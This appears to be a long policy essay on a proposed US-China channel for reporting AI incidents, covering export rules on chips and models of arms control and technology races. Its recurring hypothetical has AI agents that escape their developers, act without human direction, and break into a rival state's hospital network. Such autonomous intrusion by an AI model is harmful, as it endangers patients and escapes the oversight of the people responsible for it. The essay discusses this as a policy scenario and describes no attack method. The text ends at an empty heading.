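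The row on names contains a disagreement about what happened in the room. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", and he wants American documents to use the new term. After the talks he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The White House described this as an agreement between the two leaders. China's foreign ministry, quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, answered that it "respects the US side's wording" but did not confirm that Xi had agreed to anything, and Beijing went on writing "AI". Within a day of a friendly summit, the two governments had given different accounts of a conversation between their presidents about a minor matter, and they would have more reason to differ over an accident.

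The two names could cause trouble, even though American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The fact sheet applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies", which is vague, and many people in the field use it to mean something else. VOA quotes a November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about losing control to a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans. Nobody would describe the agents in B's hospital that way, so a government that wanted to stay silent could argue that they were ordinary software and that no "SI incident" had occurred.

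The governments could avoid this by defining the event instead of the technology. If the trigger were "a computer program that enters a system in the other country without permission and without a human directing each step", it would not matter what either side called the program. Moscow and Washington each wrote hotline messages in their own language after 1963, and an AI channel could likewise work with two names for the program.

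### What Bessent added in November

On 10 November, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the text of the speech as prepared for delivery, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), so this written record comes from only one of the two governments.

The speech goes further than the September texts in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He also described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to "serious incidents", where the September texts had only "incidents". The added word could reflect a threshold the negotiators had agreed on, or it could be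 ordinary speechwriting. The Medicare break-in might count as an incident but not a serious one.

Bessent said the dialogue was also meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". That is the danger in the hospital case, and preventing it would be a reason for a low threshold, because a rival can misread a small intrusion as preparation for a larger attack.

### The unwritten understanding of Shenzhen

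Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and other outlets reported:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
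- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are different promises. A state whose air-defence system picks its own targets and shoots down one drone would break the first, but probably not the other two, since shooting down a drone is not a major operation. A general could also approve an invasion in person and let machines choose every target afterwards, in which case the state would keep the third promise but break the first.

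VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. In the Chinese account, published by Xinhua and relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xi had been making that general point since September. The quoted passage includes no specific promise about military decisions, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's claim.

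Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin did issue a written joint declaration that day, reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence was old and needed no new negotiation, but a new one about military AI might have taken months, as the 2024 statement did.

Trump was even less specific, announcing at a White House press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He had also told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these did not destroy trillions of dollars in value. Frudd (2026) reports both remarks in *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times. Trump did not identify a rule in either remark, but his tone had changed since September, when he had wanted to leave AI where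 it was.

| Statement | Who has published it | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both governments, jointly | One decision, one kind of weapon |
| AI under human control, September 2026 | China, in its account of the summit | No particular use of AI |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent, in an interview | Three versions of differing scope |

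A promise of human control can also make warnings harder to give and to believe. Suppose the agents in B's hospital had belonged to A's armed forces instead of a company. The honest explanation would be that they acted without an order. If A said so, it would be admitting that it had let a machine take a military action on its own, which the two leaders had promised to prevent. A would therefore have one more reason to stay silent. If A did warn B, the more firmly B believed that A kept humans in charge, the less it would believe that the agents had acted without an order.

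The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing that a prompt report of a malfunction does not count as a breach, but they would first have to put the promise itself in writing.

### What is public about the channel's terms

Shortly after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent's November speech only slightly clarified which incidents would qualify. The table compares the two September texts and officials' reported remarks with what a duty officer would need.

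| Term | Made public in those texts and remarks | What a duty officer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Incidents", later "serious incidents" | Which events count, and who decides |
| Responsible offices | None, though Bessent and He discussed the proposal | Whom to contact at 3 a.m. |
| Deadline | None | How many hours, counted from the event or its discovery |
| Content | None | The minimum facts and evidence to send |
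| Confidentiality | None | Who else may see the message |
| Tests | None | How often to try the line |
| Company reporting | None | Which firms must report, and to whom |

The governments may have privately agreed on items marked "None" in the table. For example, they may have exchanged telephone numbers, which they would have good reason to keep secret. Contact lists, deadlines, message formats and test timetables can all work in secret as long as the people at both ends have them.

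A government that wanted incident reports from its companies would have to tell them the rule, so a reporting rule would be harder to keep secret than a telephone number. The lack of a public rule linking company reports to the channel is therefore stronger evidence of a real gap than the lack of a public number. The lack of a public trigger for using the channel falls between the two as evidence, because both governments could keep their threshold secret, collect a wider range of reports at home, and decide in private which ones to forward.

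War on the Rocks adds that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification. It classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step rivals take to become more transparent to each other. If that is right, a government that hid an incident would break no rule and would risk only its reputation for candour.

### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

In both September texts, the governments promised another exchange by or in November. The Korea Times thought this probably referred to the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen, and experts who spoke to VOA also expected talks during or around that summit. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. The two presidents discussed AI on 19 November, so both governments can say they kept the promise.

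It is uncertain whether officials also held a separate session. The accounts of Shenzhen by VOA, A News and The Straits Times describe what the leaders agreed, but include no heads of delegation, agenda or date for an AI dialogue. By contrast, both governments published the names of their chairs after Geneva in 2024. Technical staff could still have met quietly without being noticed, and such a meeting might have been more useful than a public one.

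It is equally unclear whether the channel is operating. In his speech Bessent spoke of an agreement to establish it, and EconoTimes reported on 12 November that the governments were still developing it. The reports from Shenzhen a week later give no opening date. The channel may already be usable without public knowledge. General Milley's call to Beijing in October 2020 became public only about a year later, and an exchange of test messages would attract much less attention. The evidence supports the claim that the two governments have agreed to build a channel, but not yet that an American official could call now and reach a Chinese official whose job is to answer.

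### Proposals for its design

Of the experts who spoke to VOA, Triolo expects a wider range of incidents to trigger the channel than Chan does. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who also spoke to VOA, distinguishes possible accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

Sisson's division makes sense for planning, because an accident calls for engineers and an attack calls for investigators and perhaps soldiers, but it would be a poor way to sort incoming messages. In the first hours after the hospital goes dark, A and B would disagree about the cause, and if A were guilty, it would report its attack as an accident. Letting the sender mark the cause as "unknown" would at least allow an honest government to send a warning before it had an explanation.

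Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, working either in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson proposes that messages reach both countries' leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The two proposals are compatible, since technical staff could handle most notices and refer a few to senior officials under a rule agreed in advance. In the hospital example, the rule might be that a minister is told of any incident that has endangered patients, while the technicians continue comparing logs.

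Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology call for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. The two governments could build that habit by reporting minor incidents to each other every month, much as Washington and Moscow did with their routine missile notices.

Chinese specialists have made compatible suggestions. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects, including communication about incidents, joint or parallel exercises, and talks on terminology. The dispute over "super intelligence" suggests that the talks on terminology should come early. An exercise would show whether the two sides apply a definition in the same way. Each could mark which of the same ten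 invented incidents it would report, and the governments could then compare lists without disclosing anything about a real company.

Kimmel, too, would start with one or two narrow working groups, and cites a 2015 agreement as a warning. During a state visit that year, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement didn't last. It depended on what a government intended, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. An incident channel would have the same problem if its trigger referred to intent.

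Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that disease control is a better model than arms control. WHO has the right to ask governments about unofficial reports of disease and get a first reply within 24 hours. Neither September text contains anything similar. In a US-China channel, the injured government would have to make the request itself, but the deadline could be the same.

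Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the US lead in AI is small enough for China to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks.

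McGuire's limit probably applies more to some of the missing terms than to others. Neither side would lose any advantage in the race by agreeing to a list of contacts, a weekly test and a one-page form. It might lose some by sharing methods for testing unreleased models or by having to explain how an agent had escaped. If McGuire is right, the governments could still complete the simple parts of the channel, which would then carry prompt warnings with little evidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET expects less, and regards a conversation about how each country sees the risks as the realistic short-term goal.

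### Other rivals

The United States and Russia could use their 2013 cyber link to send a message about AI agents, although it was not designed for AI. The Shenzhen declaration with Putin concerned nuclear war, while Bessent described the understanding on military AI as between Trump and Xi only.

India and Pakistan, and the two Koreas, also have communication lines on which one side could report an AI accident, but neither pair set up its lines for AI, so officials would have to improvise. Other rivals may have made private arrangements for AI. The American and Chinese texts of September 2026 publicly commit both governments to a channel specifically for AI incidents, which other pairs of states could copy or improve.

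## Which disagreements about the purpose of AI matter

Nine days before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told an audience in New York that the United States and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences on AI, The Straits Times reported. Many of those differences would hardly affect a warning about a hospital. The ones more likely to matter are those that would stop a state from reporting an accident that harms the other state, or from admitting inspectors.

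A disagreement about the purpose of AI can block inspections without blocking incident reports, because a report reveals much less. A report can be a page of addresses and times, sent to a government that has already seen the damage, while an inspector might learn things about a company or an army that no outsider knew. A dispute stops a report only when sending it would do more harm than the embarrassment of the accident. The report might reveal what a model can do, expose a company to sanctions, or help people at home who want to restrict AI.

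### Stated aims and actual policy

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In a June 2026 speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed AI among the "sources of national power" in which America must lead. China's State Council instead set targets for use in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

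On paper, Washington wants to build the best models, while Beijing wants to put good ones to use. Their spending looks more alike. The Pentagon gave four American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025, and the Action Plan also urged American industry to adopt a "try-first" culture toward AI. China set up a state AI fund of 60 billion yuan in January 2025, and the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Not all Chinese companies share the official emphasis on use. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

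The two governments differ more in what they regulate. Chinese companies must register public chatbots with the internet regulator and keep their output within political limits. The United States has no comparable national law, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The United States also restricts foreign access to chips, while China has restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

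A government's speeches and plans show its public position, but they don't prove its motives. Beijing may stress useful applications partly because it lacks the chips to train the largest models. If so, its stated aim could change once it has those chips.

### Keeping a lead and catching up

The American case for staying ahead is partly defensive. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital fix them or an attacker exploit them, so it matters who has it first. *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (The Korea Times, 2026) relays an interview in which Bessent called American labs "our shield." In April he had put the American lead at just three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. Two months later, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported his view of the danger. Some in Congress use harsher language. Brian Mast, who chairs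 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

China's best argument for catching up is that a country that stays behind depends on what its rival allows. The United States has repeatedly narrowed what it allows since it began restricting exports of advanced chips in 2022.

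The leader risks almost nothing by sending a short warning, since nobody can build a better model from a list of network addresses. The follower risks more. If Chinese AI agents had broken into a well-defended American hospital, China's warning would be evidence that it was closer behind than American officials thought, and American politicians could cite the warning in favour of tighter controls. But investigators could draw the same conclusion from the hospital's own logs, so staying silent would conceal little.

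Inspection could reduce the leader's advantage far more. If the lead is four months and an inspector learns a training method that saves the rival two, a single visit would halve the lead. The follower also has reasons to refuse, because inspectors might see which foreign chips it uses and how far behind it is.

Bessent also said in May that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese official who took this literally would expect Washington to close the channel once China caught up, and would have less reason to put work into it. Washington seems unlikely to do that, though, because it would most need warnings about Chinese models if they were the strongest in the world.

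### More capable models or wider use

Supporters of building more capable models argue that these could make discoveries that no number of today's models can. Supporters of wider use reply that a model raises living standards only once factories, clinics and schools adopt it. Neither argument is a reason for a government to hide from a rival that an AI security incident has disabled a hospital.

The dispute affects who would have to report. The best-documented incidents of 2026 began with American companies training or testing their models. Agents in wide commercial use would be more likely to fail on a customer's network. If the channel covered only tests of frontier models, it might carry mostly American notices, and Beijing could cite them as evidence of American recklessness. A reporting trigger based on unauthorised entry would cover accidents in both development and commercial use.

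This dispute would make equal access for inspectors hard to define, though it wouldn't rule out inspectors by itself. Chinese inspectors might ask to see a handful of American laboratories, while American inspectors might want to see thousands of Chinese factories and offices.

### Military advantage

American and Chinese commanders want much the same thing from AI. The Pentagon's strategy for an "AI-first" force, announced in January 2026, treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. If an opponent uses AI to decide in seconds, an army that waits for a person to decide could lose before that person responds.

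The governments disagree about who should have the advantage. The United States argues that a lead held by it and its allies deters war. China has argued since 2021 that no state should use AI to seek absolute military superiority, a reasonable principle that also suits the weaker side. Not all Americans agree with their government on this. The Miami Herald noted that Anthropic has clashed with Washington over the company's role in military work.

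An accident would expose details that matter a great deal to the competition between rival states. The principle of human involvement may still have "nothing to do with competition", as Bessent said of the understanding after Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times. Suppose state A's military agents were mapping state B's hospital network for use in a future war and disabled it by mistake. An honest report would reveal the operation, and even a list of addresses would show B which machines A's forces use. A would probably stay silent or blame a company. It would also refuse inspectors, because they might find other operations.

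The governments could limit the damage by reserving the AI channel for civilian systems and leaving military accidents to the defence ministries' own lines. A notice on the civilian line would then imply that no armed force was involved. B would still have to check this, because a guilty A would use the civilian line too.

### Which dangers count

Officials in both Washington and Beijing worry about losing control of AI. The US Action Plan warned that developers often cannot explain why their models behave as they do, and China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 listed AI escaping human control among its risks. The two governments disagree most about political content. China's 2023 rules require generated text to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. The Action Plan told officials to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party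 talking points.

Beijing can argue that governments are responsible for public order, and that an AI system talking to hundreds of millions of people could disrupt it more than a network outage would. Washington can answer that a state can use safety rules for censorship if it classes speech as a safety risk. Both arguments are serious, but neither applies when an incident shuts down a hospital, which officials in both countries would want back in operation.

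Disagreement about the purpose of AI would matter if escaped American agents posted political material on Chinese websites. Beijing might consider this a grave incident, while Washington might see nothing to report. The governments could agree to require warnings only for unauthorised entry and physical or economic harm, regardless of content. Beijing would still have some reason to keep inspectors out, since anyone examining a Chinese model closely could learn which topics the state tells companies to block. American companies would be equally unwilling to show Chinese officials their users' conversations.

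### Whether to slow down

Neither government has made slowing AI its policy, so this dispute is mostly within each country. VOA reported that Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", at the summit in Shenzhen. After reading Alexandr Wang's essay on losing control, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Beijing's official line is to balance development and security. In Shanghai in July 2025, the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers in asking for limits on AI behaviour that countries could verify.

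Supporters of rapid AI development argue that delay postpones medical and economic benefits and may let someone less careful take the lead. Others want to slow down because companies already lose track of their AI agents, and they expect stronger agents to do more harm before anyone notices. If the United States and China both paused now, China would stay behind, so Beijing would have grounds to suspect even a sincere American proposal.

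A report of an accident gives advocates of a pause in AI development something to cite. If a notice to Beijing leaked, an American official who opposes regulation could expect calls for new rules, as happened in Australia after the Medicare break-in. That official therefore has a reason not to tell anyone, including an ally. A confidential channel weakens this reason, but only until the injured government decides to make the incident public.

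Officials who fear a slowdown have reason to keep inspectors out. Enforcing limits on development would require inspectors, so opponents of limits may see the first visit as a step towards them. The R Street Institute objects to such limits out of the same concern.

### Who sets the rules and who gets access

In his June speech, Bessent argued that "standards can become strategy", because nations that don't help write the rules will answer to those that do, and that the world economy will become more coercive if authoritarian governments write them. Trump had already ordered his officials in July 2025 to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. That month, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. His argument is persuasive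 in countries that can't build frontier models and have no vote on how others build them.

The competition over standards would rarely affect a warning, since a form for reporting accidents favours nobody's products. The controls on access are more likely to interfere with one. American controls now focus on chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the government removed a rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced models in November 2026, after deciding not to enforce the Biden-era regulation that contained it. American companies partly decide who may use their models, and Anthropic has refused to serve majority Chinese-owned firms since September 2025. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights.

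### The chip rule of 16 November 2026

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced a rule on renting chips. Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the most advanced American chips, but many had been renting time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides a company headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That is roughly the combined performance of 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

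The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that officials will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. But The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can cover chips already installed abroad if a data centre takes on a new Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met.

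The American reason is security. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim of making it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Officials argued in the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), that renting chips must not become a way around existing limits. This argument is strong if one accepts those limits, because a model trained on rented chips can break into a hospital's computers just as well as one trained on chips its maker owns.

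China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and complained that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The explicit charge of "containment" came from Chen Hong, a Shanghai academic (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). The strongest version of this charge is that the licence requirement restrains China's development in general, because it applies to a Chinese firm designing medicines as well as to one writing attack software.

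The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, that before the rule China was on course to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027. If enforcement cut off all of that, China's other sources would have to grow by about half to make up the loss.

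The two accounts of the rule are compatible. Bessent openly wants American labs to keep their lead, and slowing a rival can be a way of seeking security. The official texts don't show how much each aim mattered to the people who wrote the rule. Interests in the rule also differed within each country. The announcement stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement between American agencies. The day after the announcement, shares in the Chinese model developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by up to 9%.

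Suppose a Beijing company runs its agents on rented American chips in Malaysia, and the agents disable a hospital in Ohio. A useful warning would list the addresses the agents worked from, which would lead American investigators to the Malaysian data centre and then to its Chinese customer. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security holds that supplying chips for such rentals has been illegal since 2023, although the bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The addresses would therefore support China's claim of an accident but also be evidence of an export violation. The company might delay its report, or Beijing might send the warning without the addresses, which would leave Washington with little evidence beyond China's word.

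In the earlier example about concealed accidents, a government lost 6 units if it reported an accident and 10 if it was found to have concealed one. If a report also revealed the rented chips and brought sanctions worth 3 units, the chance of discovery needed to justify reporting would rise from 60% to 90%. This assumes that Washington wouldn't otherwise learn about the chips. If discovery of the accident also brought those sanctions, the required chance would be only about 69%.

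The rule may make discovery more likely, because suppliers must now find out whom a data centre serves. After an attack, American officials could ask the operator which customers had rented the machines. But the rule could also push Chinese companies to use chips in China, where American investigators could learn much less.

Which office receives the warning matters here. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks. His department wrote the chip rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Karson and Koh prefer as the technical partner, belongs to the Commerce Department, as does the bureau that enforces the rule. A Chinese company would have reason to fear that its accident report would reach the enforcers. It would have even more reason to fear inspectors, who could count the chips themselves.

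Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen despite the dispute, which The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* had suggested might affect the planned dialogue on AI safety. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug. But a friendly summit is poor evidence of what a company in Beijing would do after an accident, since the presidents had nothing incriminating to disclose.

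### Fear of accidents and agreement on ends

A shared fear of accidents probably helped the two governments agree on a sentence about the channel, but whether it would outweigh the threat of sanctions and lead them to report an accident depends on the incident. Suppose mistaken retaliation would mean a loss of 20 units for A, and silence makes it 20 percentage points more likely. Silence then adds 4 units to A's expected loss, which lowers the chance of discovery needed to justify a report from 90% to 50%. If silence makes retaliation only 5 points more likely, the required chance is still 80%. Fear therefore adds the least incentive to report small incidents, which would give the duty officers their practice.

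The fear that hiding an accident could lead to conflict also affects companies less than governments. The company that learns of the accident first has sanctions and lawsuits to worry about, and it may doubt that anyone would go to war over damage to a hospital.

The opposite claim is that rivals must agree on what AI is for before they can cooperate on its dangers. The table gives a rough assessment of whether each dispute matters.

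| Dispute | Would it stop a report? | Would it stop inspectors? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead or catching up | Rarely | Yes, at leading laboratories |
| More capable models or wider use | No | Not by itself |
| Military advantage | Often, if armed forces ran the agents | Yes |
| Which dangers count | Mainly for political content | In part |
| Whether to slow down | Sometimes, for fear of leaks | Yes, if officials expect limits to follow |
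| Rules and access | Yes, if it reveals restricted chips | Yes, at data centres |

Rival states could report AI security incidents to each other despite most disagreements about the purpose of AI. Even inspections don't require rivals to resolve their ideological disagreements. Under their 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants, although they still disagreed about capitalism and communism. They could accept inspectors because they had agreed to give up the missiles the treaty banned. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to give up its best AI models, which makes inspections at AI laboratories much harder to accept.

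Aviation offers a closer comparison. In March 2022 a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. International rules entitle the country that designed an aircraft to take part in the investigation, and American investigators arrived within two weeks. The rules also state that an investigation is meant to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. Chinese authorities still hadn't published a final report three years later, but they had let the American investigators in without the two governments settling any larger dispute.

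Governments sharing an AI warning channel could agree on what reports are for. Washington could promise in writing not to use a Chinese accident report as evidence in an export case, and Beijing could promise not to use an American one to support countermeasures. A company might abuse this protection by reporting a trivial incident to excuse a large violation. The promise should cover only the report, so that officials can still punish any violation they can prove from other sources.

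## Studies of what rivals could verify and what checking would reveal

When B checks A's warning about the hospital, it has a single event to examine, much of the evidence is on its own machines, and one accurate log can support the warning. Verifying a promise is harder because it usually means confirming that something has not happened. If A promised to test large groups of agents only at approved sites, B would have to know about every place in A where such a test could run, and no log can show that A has no secret data centre. B would also have to keep checking for as long as the promise lasted.

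### Enough transparency, but not too much

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer to agree on limits, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this partly to fear of cheating and partly to the risks of inspection. A state could prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors might also learn how to attack it.

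An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement is that cheating must be likely enough to be detected that states are better off complying. Their security requirement is that the checks must reveal so little that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than attack or build more weapons.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals can always reach an agreement if checking reveals nothing else of military value, however tempting it is to cheat. Suppose a state gains 10 units if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. It will comply if the chance of detection is above 25%. But suppose every ten percentage points of detection also give the inspecting state secrets worth 2 units in an attack, and that it would lose 8 units by breaking the agreement. Inspections are then safe up to a 40% chance of detection, so an agreement is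 possible between 25% and 40%. If the same inspections revealed secrets worth 4 units, they would be safe only up to 20%, and no agreement would be possible.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. An inspector who learned enough to confirm that the office was no longer hiding banned programmes could also have learned how to get past Saddam's guards. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

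Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships in the dockyards, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how few military supplies it had.

In the talks that led to the 1987 missile treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The negotiators settled for narrower access, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Officials may therefore exaggerate the danger of inspections for their own reasons, and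 Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes largely from what officials said and wrote. New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) adds that uncertainty after a change of leadership can make arms control possible. Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of missile talks.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) distinguishes two features of this overlap that matter. The first is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. If the two look alike, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to check compliance with a limit. The second, which the paper calls integration, is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

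War on the Rocks contrasts missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large and immobile and has no civilian equivalent. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building that houses it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

AI is more like the fermenter, because an inspector would have to look at the work itself to find out whether a data centre was training a military model. The same machines might also hold a bank's records and the company's best unreleased model. The missile sensor worked because it measured a physical difference that experts on both sides could confirm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds no equivalent for AI, since researchers can't yet read a network's inner workings well enough to produce evidence all experts would accept.

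### Two models of a technology race

Checking may also show rivals how close they are in capability, and that knowledge can itself be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI succeeds equals the safety level the winner chose, and if the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success somewhere in between, depending on how much it dislikes the rival.

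Take two teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and let capability range from 0 to 2. The model's formulas then give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Their own and the rival's | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has an even chance of winning, so it loses at least as much as it gains by cutting safety. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut safety to catch up. If they also know each other's, even a strong team cuts safety when its rival is close behind.

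Knowing the rival's capability can lower the risk. If each team values the rival's success at 0.5 and capability ranges only from 0 to 1, the risk falls from 56% to 42%.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the best score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled a race between two states with a variable called decisiveness, which sets how strongly their scores determine the winner. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead in score wins 65% of the time. At a decisiveness of 1, it wins only 52% of the time and has little reason to give up safety for a small lead. In their plotted example, where enmity between the states is strong, open knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, open knowledge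 is safer on balance because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

They illustrate this with past races. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about missiles he didn't have, and the US Air Force believed America was falling far behind. The United States built quickly, and in 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The Sputnik launch of 1957, by contrast, publicly showed that the space race was close, and Washington sped up its own satellite programme. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose and classified them knowing how each had turned out.

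#### Does an incident report reveal capability?

In both models, capability means whatever helps a state build the decisive technology first. B would learn little about that from a list of addresses and times. It would learn almost nothing about A's research if A's agents got into the hospital with a weak password, and more if they found an unknown flaw in well-defended software within minutes. But B's own technicians could probably discover how the agents got in by examining the hospital's machines. The computing power behind the agents would be more revealing, but A's draft notice omits it, along with the name of the model.

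A report does reveal something about safety, because it shows that the company's precautions failed. B might conclude that A is neglecting safety in order to win, and take fewer precautions itself. Or it might realise that agents are harder to contain than it had thought, and take more care. The models leave out this second response because they assume that everyone already knows how much each precaution helps.

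Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered a race in which either side's carelessness can cause a disaster, not only the winner's. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each has less control over whether a disaster happens. Escaped agents fit this version better than the basic one, since they can do damage long before anyone has won.

Under the two models, A has little reason to withhold a notice, but it has a reason to leave out technical details, especially if the rivals are close and expect a small lead to decide the race.

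### Counting chips and data centres

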